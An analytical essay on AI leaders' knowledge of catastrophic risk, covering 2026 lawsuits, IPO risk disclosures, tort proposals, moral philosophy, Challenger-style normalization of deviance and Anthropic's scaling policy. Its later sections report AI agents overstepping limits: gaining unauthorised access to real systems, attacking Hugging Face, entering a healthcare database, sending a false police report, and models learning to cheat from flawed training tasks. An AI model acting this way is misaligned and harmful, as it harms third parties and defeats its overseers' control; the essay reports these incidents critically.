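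On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The groups argue that the companies are more to blame because they know the risk. "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems," they allege. They cite Amodei's 25 percent estimate and Altman's remark about the end of the world, which CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* dates to 2015. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the four groups, called the companies' practices "reckless" in a statement that Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reprinted.

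Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites incidents, beginning with the OpenAI agents' attack in July, which the company took days to discover. It then describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are closer to Ford's crash tests than any percentage is, because they show particular failures that the companies now know about.

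The groups argue that the companies' practices are unfair under California's competition law and create a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Knowledge matters for the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. The plaintiffs face two obstacles: private parties who sue under the competition law must show that they have lost money or property, and most of the harm the groups fear hasn't happened. In early December the case was only a few weeks old, and Meta had declined to comment.

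In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on nearly the opposite theory, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. That is closer to the case against the cigarette companies. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A company can face both kinds of suit at once if its chief executive warns about the technology in interviews while its marketing reassures customers about the product.

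### The warnings in the share prospectuses

Semafor, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how lawyers would word it. Anthropic's lawyers soon had to write such a warning. In the draft that Wang and Soni saw in September, the company spent roughly 80 of 261 pages on risks and 48 on its business. SpaceX had spent about 38 of 277 pages on risks. Wang and Soni wrote that few public companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

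The version that Anthropic filed publicly in October kept the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed 93 pages of risks. The company admitted that its models might gain access to other people's systems, and that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

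SpaceX listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among its risk factors and said they might be harsher than its standard products, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

Risk warnings in a prospectus help to shield a company from later lawsuits, as Wang (2026) noted when SpaceX's risks became public. But they could also help plaintiffs who aren't investors. A hospital that sued Anthropic over a runaway agent, for example, could quote the prospectus to prove that the company had foreseen the accident.

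Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He complains that, to sound as normal as possible, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI as a fairly ordinary problem. If he is right, Anthropic has begun to resemble the concealer in a document where the law requires it to be frank, and Amodei's claim that it never hid the risks looks weaker. But a phrase like "existential risks to humanity" is hard to miss, and a company trying to hide the danger would be unlikely to write 93 pages.

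### Damages for a catastrophe nobody survives

Punitive damages can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because afterwards there would be no court and nobody to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

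The size of the award follows from the odds. Suppose that a model has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster worth $100 trillion, far too large for anyone to pay. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose also that it has a one in a hundred chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. Then:

punitive damages = expected uncompensable harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident = $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

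A company that expects to pay $10 billion one time in a hundred has as much reason to be careful as one that expects to pay for the whole disaster. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would charge more for riskier models. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that this insurance might be hard to find.

Weil would award punitive damages without proof that anyone was malicious or reckless. The amount would depend on how dangerous the system was, so a leader's knowledge and interviews would matter much less. But somebody would still have to estimate the chance of disaster, and if courts relied on the companies' own figures, the companies would have a reason to understate them.

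### Whether punishing candour teaches silence

If an honest estimate of extinction risk can expose a company to punitive damages, its lawyers will tell the chief executive not to give one. The public would then know less, and the companies that hid the most would do best.

There is some evidence for the worry that companies are punished for being candid about risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi described car accidents to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and asked how they would punish the manufacturer. They tended to be harsher when the company had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save, even though regulators want companies to make that comparison. A jury might react similarly to an executive who puts the risk from AI at 25 percent. AI companies are also criticised for candour outside court. When Anthropic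 disclosed a cyberattack that used its own model, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence, as Rogelberg recounts.

American law already protects some kinds of honesty. In 1986 Massachusetts became the first state to keep expressions of sympathy after an accident out of evidence. A legislator's daughter had been killed when a car hit her bicycle, and the driver had never apologised, for fear that a court would treat an apology as an admission. Most states now have a similar law, often only for doctors. Many of these laws, including California's, protect "I'm sorry you were hurt" but allow "I'm sorry I hurt you" to be used in court. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs also can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise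 not make repairs.

The apology laws have a mixed record. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found in 2011 that they sped up settlements. But in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Viscusi found that the laws didn't reduce doctors' risk of malpractice claims, and that doctors who don't regularly perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit. One possible reason is that an apology alerts patients to a mistake they didn't know about.

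These laws also protect people who speak after the harm. A driver who apologises can't undo the collision, so a court loses little by ignoring his apology. An AI leader gives his warning before the harm, while he can still act. If courts had to ignore it, he could describe a danger in detail, do nothing about it, and then keep the jury from hearing the best evidence that he knew. Such a rule would have helped Ford at its 1978 trial.

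Staying silent about the risk protects a company less than it seems to. Brown & Williamson's private memo from its lawyer became public, and so did the OpenAI founders' emails. A silent company's files or former employees can reveal what it knew, and it then looks as if it hid the risk. Amodei seems to see a commercial version of this problem. He has acknowledged that AI suffers from a crisis of trust, with people afraid that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

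Courts and the public can reduce the pressure to stay silent by punishing concealment more heavily than candour, and by judging those who warn of a risk on the precautions they took, not on how alarming they sounded. Legislators can do more by making disclosure compulsory. The laws Anthropic has supported in California, New York and, according to Amodei, Illinois do this. Where such a law applies, a lawyer can't advise a client to keep quiet, because withholding the information would be illegal.

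## How doing wrong for good reasons can change a leader's character

Courts and critics judge a leader by what he knew when he took a risk. Philosophers have also asked how taking such risks for years changes him. Even if the AI race justifies a company head's decision to build, he must still judge with each release how much danger the race forces him to accept, and the habit of accepting danger may make him worse at judging it.

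### Aristotle and Machiavelli

Aristotle taught in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire a character much as they acquire a craft. They become good or bad builders by building well or badly, and they become just by doing just things. He thought people could control this process at the start but would find it hard to reverse later, just as someone can choose not to throw a stone but can't call it back once it's thrown. On this view, each time a leader overrules his worries to release a model, he becomes more disposed to overrule them again.

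Aristotle's example of a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm seems to be an exception to the idea that people become what they repeatedly do. The captain isn't learning to be wasteful, because he would never do it for its own sake. Walzer's dirty-handed politician looks similar, since he hates the torture he orders. But the captain goes back to carrying cargo when the storm ends. If he threw other people's goods overboard on every voyage, and grew richer each time, it would be harder to believe in his regret. Aristotle thought the pleasure or pain people feel in their acts is a sign of their character.

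Machiavelli's advice that rulers learn how not to be good assumes that they can stop doing wrong. In *The Prince* he approves of cruelty only when a ruler commits it all at once, out of necessity, and then gives it up. He condemns cruelty that starts small and grows. But later in the book he says that hardly anyone can change his nature to suit the times, especially if he has always prospered by acting one way. In the *Discourses* he adds that a good man will rarely seize power by bad means, and that a bad man who has seized it will rarely use it well.

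### Williams on reluctance

Bernard Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, was less interested in murderous princes than in ordinary politicians, who mislead people, break promises and form alliances with people they find distasteful. His argument has four steps:

1. Politics regularly calls for such acts. Someone who refused ever to do them could not seriously pursue even good political ends.
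2. The victims can fairly complain that the politician wronged them, even when the act was justified. This is unlike breaking a routine promise to save a drowning child, where nobody could reasonably complain after hearing the explanation.
3. No one has a disposition that consists simply in getting these decisions right every time. People judge with the help of habitual feelings, and in a group they also depend on shared expectations about which objections anyone may raise.
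4. Someone who feels no reluctance about a necessary wrong therefore has little to hold him back from an unnecessary one.

Williams concluded that politicians have little chance of refusing an unnecessary wrong unless they are also reluctant to commit a necessary one. He wanted this reluctance to affect their decisions, not just make them miserable while they acted ruthlessly. He also thought it was the correct response to an act that is wrong even when necessary.

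Williams thought the most insidious cases were those in which the act achieves nothing noble and only keeps the politician going, or keeps a worthy project from becoming impossible later. Staying at the frontier plays the same role in AI leaders' argument for racing. A company needs revenue to buy computing power, and computing power to keep its influence, so its leader can call almost any release necessary. Williams also noticed that the stakes in politics are so large that even a small chance of success can seem to justify an act, and the victims may find that their rights were violated "for the sake of an outside chance". An AI company leader who hopes to cure most diseases could justify an act in the same way.

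One objection is that reluctance isn't the only thing that can restrain a leader. A pilot doesn't need to dread taking off with ice on the wings if a checklist stops him. Likewise, a leader with no scruples could do less harm if an outside body could block his releases. Fear can also restrain him, since he has a selfish reason to be careful if he expects to die in the catastrophe. Reluctance therefore matters most where outside checks are weak, as they still are for frontier AI.

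Reluctance also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because Weber's suffering servant can feel terrible about every wrong and still commit them all. Suppose two leaders each face 20 risky releases, and the race forces only two of them. The reluctant leader goes ahead with those two and three others, while the other leader goes ahead with all 20. Someone who watched only the two forced releases couldn't tell the leaders apart, so the releases a leader could have delayed without losing his place reveal much more about him.

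Williams also assumes that reluctance lasts. He asks which people politics attracts and promotes, but says little about what happens to a reluctant person who repeatedly acts against that reluctance. Aristotle's account suggests that the reluctance will fade. If both are right, a leader becomes slightly less able to recognise unjustified wrongs each time they commit a justified one.

### What repeated warnings could do

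Unlike most of Williams's politicians, AI leaders keep telling the public that their work is dangerous, which could affect their reluctance in several ways.

Stating the odds of extinction publicly may keep a leader reluctant about building frontier AI. A chief executive who has said on television that AI might kill everyone can hardly complain when an engineer says it in a meeting. If his warnings were having this effect, staff would quote them back to him, he would sometimes delay a release because of them, and they would become more specific as new evidence arrived.

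Stating the odds of extinction hundreds of times could also dull a leader's feeling about them. He would then give the same figure in the same phrases after a serious incident as before it, and spend less time on the danger before each release.

Warning about the danger could also replace a leader's reluctance to add to it. Much as in moral licensing, he would feel he had dealt with the danger because he had spoken about it. His warnings would grow stronger without changing his decisions.

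Finally, the warnings could drive out colleagues who still feel reluctant. When a leader puts the odds of extinction at 25 percent and keeps building, employees who take the figure seriously may leave and calmer ones stay. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees are uneasy, and 15 of them resign and are replaced by people who aren't. The uneasy share falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher would have to follow the same people over several years to distinguish this from a dulling of employees' unease.

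### Experiments on repeated lying

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known evidence for dulling. It adapted a coin-jar game that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had used to study conflicts of interest. Fifty-five volunteers looked at photographs of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, how much was in each. The volunteers believed their partner expected accurate guesses to pay them both. In some rounds, though, the volunteers knew, and thought the partner did not, that they would earn more if the partner guessed too high. Nobody told them to lie. The researchers measured lying by comparing each volunteer's advice with what the same volunteer had said about the same jar when honesty paid best.

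Volunteers exaggerated by about £7 on average when lying paid them at their partner's expense, and by about £13 when it paid them both. In both cases the lies grew over a round of 60 jars. When lying would have helped the partner and cost the volunteer money, volunteers hardly lied, and their lies didn't grow. In a second experiment, with 25 people, lies that benefited only the volunteer grew, but lies that benefited only the partner did not grow significantly. Asked afterwards about their strategy, nobody in the first experiment said they had tried to lie more and more.

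Twenty-five of the volunteers played the game in a brain scanner. As the round went on, lies of the same size were accompanied by less activity in and around the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The more sharply this activity fell, the more the next lie tended to grow. Garrett and colleagues suggest that lying had come to feel less bad, though they warn that feelings should be inferred from brain activity with caution.

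These results are only partly reassuring for leaders who say they build AI for everyone's sake. Lies told purely for someone else did not escalate. But the lies were largest when both the liar and the other person gained, and success would bring these leaders money and fame too.

*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different game. Thirty-six students judged whether more dots lay to the left or the right of a diagonal line. They earned half a cent for answering "left" and five cents for answering "right", whether or not the answer was correct. Nineteen of them switched to giving the profitable answer every time, on average around the 41st of 100 trials. After that they answered in about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.7, which suggests that they had stopped considering the question. Reeck and Ariely found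 the pattern again in later experiments and in other researchers' data. But Ariely also worked on the 2016 study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

*Cognitive load promotes honesty*, however, describes an experiment in which dishonesty seemed to decline slightly over time, an exploratory finding. The paper suggests that pay may explain the difference from Garrett's results, because its participants earned money on every correct trial, while Garrett's participants expected to be paid for only one, chosen at random.

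A leader's warning might also work as a moral reminder to himself. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a test than people who had recalled books they read at school. When 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants, they did not find this effect, so general reminders of morality may do very little.

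More specific reminders seem to work better. Reeck and Ariely found that people were less likely to slide into constant cheating when something drew attention to their own self-interested choices. They also describe experiments by Welsh and colleagues (2015), in which everyone faced the same temptation in the final round, but people cheated most if it had grown gradually. People cheated less if they had first written down an outcome they wanted to avoid and how they planned to avoid it. AI models also become more dangerous gradually, one release at a time. If these findings hold up, a leader who says what he stands to gain from the next release, and what he will do to prevent a disaster, protects his judgement better than one who repeats the odds of extinction.

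### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura explained how people with ordinary consciences can do terrible things without feeling guilty. People normally condemn themselves when they break their own standards, but they can disengage this self-condemnation by telling themselves that the act serves a higher purpose or that others do worse. They can also give the act a milder name, spread the responsibility around a group, play down the harm or think of the victims as less than human. As Reeck and Ariely summarise his view, the acts become more serious as self-reproach weakens, until people do with little anguish what they once considered unacceptable.

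The race rationale contains at least two of Bandura's devices of moral disengagement, an appeal to a higher purpose and a comparison with worse people. It may still be true, just as a surgeon is right to say that cutting someone open serves a higher purpose. Bandura's list can show that a justification could ease a leader's conscience, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a survey of staff at prisons in three southern US states. Members of execution teams gave the strongest justifications for executions and accepted the least responsibility for them. Support staff who comforted the families involved showed the least moral disengagement. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether carrying out executions changed the team members or whether people already comfortable with the work joined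 the teams. Similarly, if an AI executive seems calm about extinction, the job may have changed them, or they may have been calm before they took it.

Rehearsing a justification may itself do harm. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports that people who had behaved unethically and then justified it on moral grounds were more likely to behave unethically again. The effect was stronger in people for whom being moral was a smaller part of their self-image. Two of the studies used imaginary scenarios. If the finding applies to executives, citing the AI race to justify their work in every interview is more dangerous for leaders who see being moral as less central to who they are.

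People can also correct a flattering belief about themselves if they get feedback. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people who had done well on a test because they had the answers overestimated how well they would do on later tests without them. Their overconfidence gradually faded as they saw their real scores, but another chance to cheat could bring it back. A leader who believes that his company makes the world safer gets no feedback this clear, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. The closest thing he gets is an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

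### Distress that builds up

Nurses' experiences suggest that acting against one's moral judgment can sharpen the conscience rather than dull it. In the UK Moral Distress Education Project's *Elizabeth Epstein, Ph.D., RN, Interview Transcript* (2013), Epstein, a nursing researcher, defines moral distress as what people feel when they believe they know the right action but something keeps them from taking it. A nurse may feel it when she has to keep giving aggressive treatment to a dying patient.

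Epstein and Hamric (2009) argue in *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* that moral distress accumulates. Each episode leaves some distress behind, which they call moral residue, so the next episode starts from a higher level. On an imaginary ten-point scale, a nurse's distress might rise to six and settle at two, then rise to seven after the next case and settle at three. They based the model on interviews with nurses and physicians, which are better for learning what distress feels like than for measuring how fast it grows. *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress* notes that moral distress leads some nurses to leave their jobs or the profession.

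The model fits chief executives badly. Epstein and Hamric describe people with "little power to change the system", but Amodei and his co-founders control most of the votes on ordinary matters at Anthropic. *What is Moral Distress?*, a paper from the University of Essex, also distinguishes moral distress from a moral dilemma, in which someone feels torn between two moral options. A leader with dirty hands is closer to facing a dilemma, because he thinks going ahead is right. The model better fits a safety researcher whose managers release an AI system she believes isn't ready.

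Both findings could be true of the same company. Unease may fade in people who choose the act and profit from it, and grow in people who have to go along with it. Executives would then become calmer while some of their staff became more distressed, until those staff left. But Samuel Marks said that Anthropic's more senior employees are the more concerned ones, which is some evidence against this.

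Neither kind of research studied executives. The volunteers in the coin-jar game lied about pennies for an hour or so, expected no punishment and probably knew that lying was wrong. An AI leader thinks he is doing right, and faces journalists, regulators and his own staff for years. Garrett and colleagues suggest that risk-taking might escalate as lying does, but they didn't test it. Nurses see their patients suffer, while the people an AI leader endangers are mostly strangers who may never be harmed.

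### Musk's "somewhat reconciled"

When Musk launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, according to Axios. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be good for humanity, and added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Fortune (2025) reports that he found it somewhat unnerving to have an intelligence far superior to our own, and Scientific American (2025) reports that he said it was frightening to make an AI smarter than humans.

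On a charitable reading, Musk was talking about acceptance. People with a serious illness often accept that they may die and still take their medicine. Musk had warned about AI for more than a decade, thought it would arrive whatever he did, and had stopped letting the fear spoil his life. He qualified his statement with "somewhat" and still called the prospect frightening. On this reading, his wish to be there was curiosity or a dark joke, and he was more honest about his state of mind than a rehearsed executive would have been.

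On the uncharitable reading, Musk had reconciled himself to human extinction, the thing that, in Williams's terms, he most needed to stay reluctant about. Unlike a patient accepting his own death, Musk was talking about everyone's, and nobody can come to terms with a disaster on behalf of eight billion other people. He also talked like a spectator, although he owned one of the companies that might cause it.

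The remark alone doesn't settle which reading is right, but his company's conduct helps. Nolan (2025) pointed out the following week, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that xAI had released the model without publishing any account of its safety testing. Competition hardly forced that omission, since writing such a report takes little time compared with training a model. Williams would expect this kind of avoidable lapse from someone whose reluctance has faded. But this is one company's behaviour over one release, and hurry or disorganisation could also explain it.

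Musk kept his estimate of the danger at 10 to 20 percent while describing himself as more at peace with it. That is consistent with a dulled conscience, though age or ordinary coping could also explain it. He still seems willing to speak out, since in September 2026 he proposed that developers test each other's models for deception and weapons.

### Who leaves and who stays

In June 2025 Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology's power. Coxon is among those who have resigned since. These companies employed thousands of people, so ten departures can't have changed the average employee much, but they could have mattered more in the small groups that decide whether a model is safe to release. Some people probably also leave for the same reason and say nothing.

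Williams expected organisations to filter people in this way. He noted that the ambition needed to reach the top doesn't always come with good judgement, and he wanted there to be honourable jobs just below the top for less aggressive people. He also worried that if only people who don't mind disagreeable acts enter politics, nobody will be left to object to such acts. He thought a better outcome was possible, in which a less ruthless group holds out against more ruthless outsiders. Anthropic describes itself in much this way.

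Reluctant people who leave an AI company don't always leave the industry. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, they founded a competitor. OpenAI no longer had some of its most worried people, and there was one more company in the race.

Many who stay say they reduce the danger from inside. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that if he left, the company might hire someone less worried, and the models would arrive just as fast, with less safety research. The argument is reasonable, and strongest for people doing safety work that the company would otherwise not do. Williams called this general argument "working from within", and said it had kept "many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures" for a very long time.

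He also explained why outsiders find this hard to judge. A politician who refuses to resign may be protecting his cause or his career, and because he serves the cause through his career, even he may struggle to tell which. An AI researcher with valuable shares is in the same position.

Resignation is also effective partly because people don't see it as a calculation. A researcher who would never leave, because he can always argue that he is more useful inside, can't credibly threaten to resign when his managers ignore him. And if repeated compromise dulls people, as the experiments suggest, by staying he may slowly lose the unease that made him useful. He could protect himself by writing down, early in the job, what would make him resign and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

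## Whether AI companies have grown used to the risks they state

An organisation can get used to danger even if nobody in it becomes callous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying how NASA had grown used to danger before it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

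On the space shuttle Challenger, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets failed, and hot gas burned through the rocket wall. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and it was 36°F at lift-off. A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers had broken safety rules to keep to their schedule.

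Vaughan at first believed this and picked the case as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes what changed her mind. Thirteen months into the project, she examined the three most controversial rule violations and found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, and a manager then waived it before every remaining flight. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review, but the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore".

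She then worked through the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 and found that engineers and managers had repeated the same sequence, launch after launch:

1. A warning sign. After a flight, engineers found damage to the O-rings that the design didn't allow for, and treated it as a possible danger.
2. A technical account. They analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable.
3. A new baseline. The first such decision set a figure for how much damage they could tolerate, and the shuttle's safe return made it a precedent.
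4. A larger departure. They compared the next damage with the precedent instead of with the original design, so slightly deeper erosion looked like a little more of something normal.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved thought they were doing their jobs properly, and only outsiders looking back saw any deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she attributed the disaster to a mistake, not misconduct.

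Several things kept anyone from noticing how far NASA had moved. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that a damaged flight was often followed by an undamaged one, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Once damage became frequent, it looked routine. Senior officials saw little of the argument, because a day of debate over thick packets of charts at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. Money mattered too. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the O-rings, because NASA lost an expensive rocket if the parachutes failed, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic cost.

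### Feynman's two estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely the shuttle was to fail. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports answers ranging from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that at the managers' odds, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

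Feynman noticed that NASA's safety reviews had gradually become less strict because people kept arguing that the same risk had caused no failure before. In one case, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings weren't designed to erode at all. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it hasn't fallen down.

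He compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, because the engineers had analysed the damage and believed it was safe to fly. But whatever they believed, he was right that past safe flights were weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100 percent. A perfect record was likely on either estimate, so it gave the managers very little reason to prefer their own.

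NASA's managers put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000, whereas heads of AI companies such as Amodei openly state high odds. The people at the top of NASA were the least worried, while Samuel Marks says the most senior employees at Anthropic are the most concerned. If AI companies have normalised danger, they have grown used to a risk they still consider large.

They also make smaller claims about particular models, and those are closer to NASA's estimates. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That rating is compatible with Amodei's 25 percent, which covers all developers and much more capable future systems. But a company that releases one model at a time can judge each release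 by the smaller claim and never have to use the 25 percent.

### Drift, revision and learning

When a company becomes less strict, it may have drifted without noticing, openly changed its rule, or learned that it had overrated the risk. Each would leave different traces:

| | Unnoticed drift | Open revision | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Stays the same while practice loosens | Changes on a stated date | Changes only where the new evidence applies |
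| The reason given | None, or that nothing went wrong last time | Cost, competition or practicality | Test results or experience |
| The company's own estimate of the risk | Stays put, or falls without new evidence | Need not change | Falls |
| How outsiders find out | After an accident, or by inspection | The company announces it | The company publishes the evidence |

Vaughan's findings suggest that drift and open revision can overlap. NASA's waivers were signed and recorded, so every step was a deliberate decision that colleagues could look up, but people lost track of how far the steps had taken them from the original design. An AI company could likewise publish every change to its safety rules and still drift if its staff and critics compare each version only with the one before.

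### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

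Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. In it, Anthropic used the race rationale, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while careless rivals carried on. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

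Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and listed past changes. Critics noticed immediately. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any laboratory's promises.

Anthropic lowered its commitments without claiming to have learned that the danger was smaller. Anthropic (2026) said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. By August it had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models. If it had found its fears exaggerated, it would have lowered its risk estimates too.

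Some of the changes on the list also reflect learning. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and act on its own, at the level it had first worried about, didn't need the stricter safeguards. Reaching that level became a "checkpoint" that called for more testing instead of an automatic trigger. The same revision allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

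In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. A reader who compared each version of the policy only with the one before it could accept every change and still be surprised by how much the policy changed between 2023 and 2026.

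However, drift can't explain the changes that made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research in 2024 and another for weapons development in 2025. Version 3.0 requires regular public risk reports and outside review of some of them. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, which was the commitment most likely to cost it a great deal of money.

Anthropic kept part of the old promise in an appendix. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its strongest competitors all have good safeguards and its own fall short. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it concedes that it often won't know enough.

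If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because other developers would pose similar risks anyway, the policy also requires its board and a separate body of trustees to approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. This at least requires someone to put the marginal risk in writing, though everyone who approves the report is part of Anthropic's own governance.

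Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rule openly and before it had to break it. But it withdrew its promise to pause because pausing might become expensive, which is when such a promise matters most. Amodei had also used the policy as his main evidence that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. If rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards, they may also follow it in dropping them. Mowshowitz reports critics asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

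### Agents that reached real systems

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, also during tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

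Some of this fits the prediction that outsiders discover drift. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident dated from April and that nobody had detected it for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The events before the incidents are closer to Vaughan's account. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in its models. Some models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and may have explained away signs that the surroundings were real. They were also willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents published with earlier models, but it admitted in September that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity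 was present". The company knew about this kind of fault but not how severe it could become, much as NASA knew that its O-rings eroded but not how deeply they might erode on a cold morning.

According to the same August post, by spring 2026 Anthropic was making new reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could vet them. A badly built task can teach a model to cheat, so the company screens tasks automatically and has people check the flagged ones. In some cases the reviewers dismissed warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A NASA manager had described the rising launch rate to Vaughan in similar terms: "We were just getting buried under all this stuff."

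Anthropic also failed to run its filters against biological weapons on some of its own work. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that the company left them off in about 133 million conversations with contractors until April 2026. When Anthropic promised in version 3.0, in February 2026, to maintain or improve such protections, the filters had already been off in these conversations for about nine months.

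Leaving a switch in the wrong position is an oversight. It becomes normalization only if people notice the gap and get used to it, and The Next Web doesn't establish that anyone did. The reviewers are a better example because they saw the warnings and explained them away. But most automated alarms produce some false positives, and Anthropic has since tightened the criteria for dismissing an alarm.

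Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture when they testified to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. The Indian Express quotes Jacob Coxon as telling the council, "The companies run on a startup mindset: Move fast, break things, fix them later." Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta replied that safety was their top priority.

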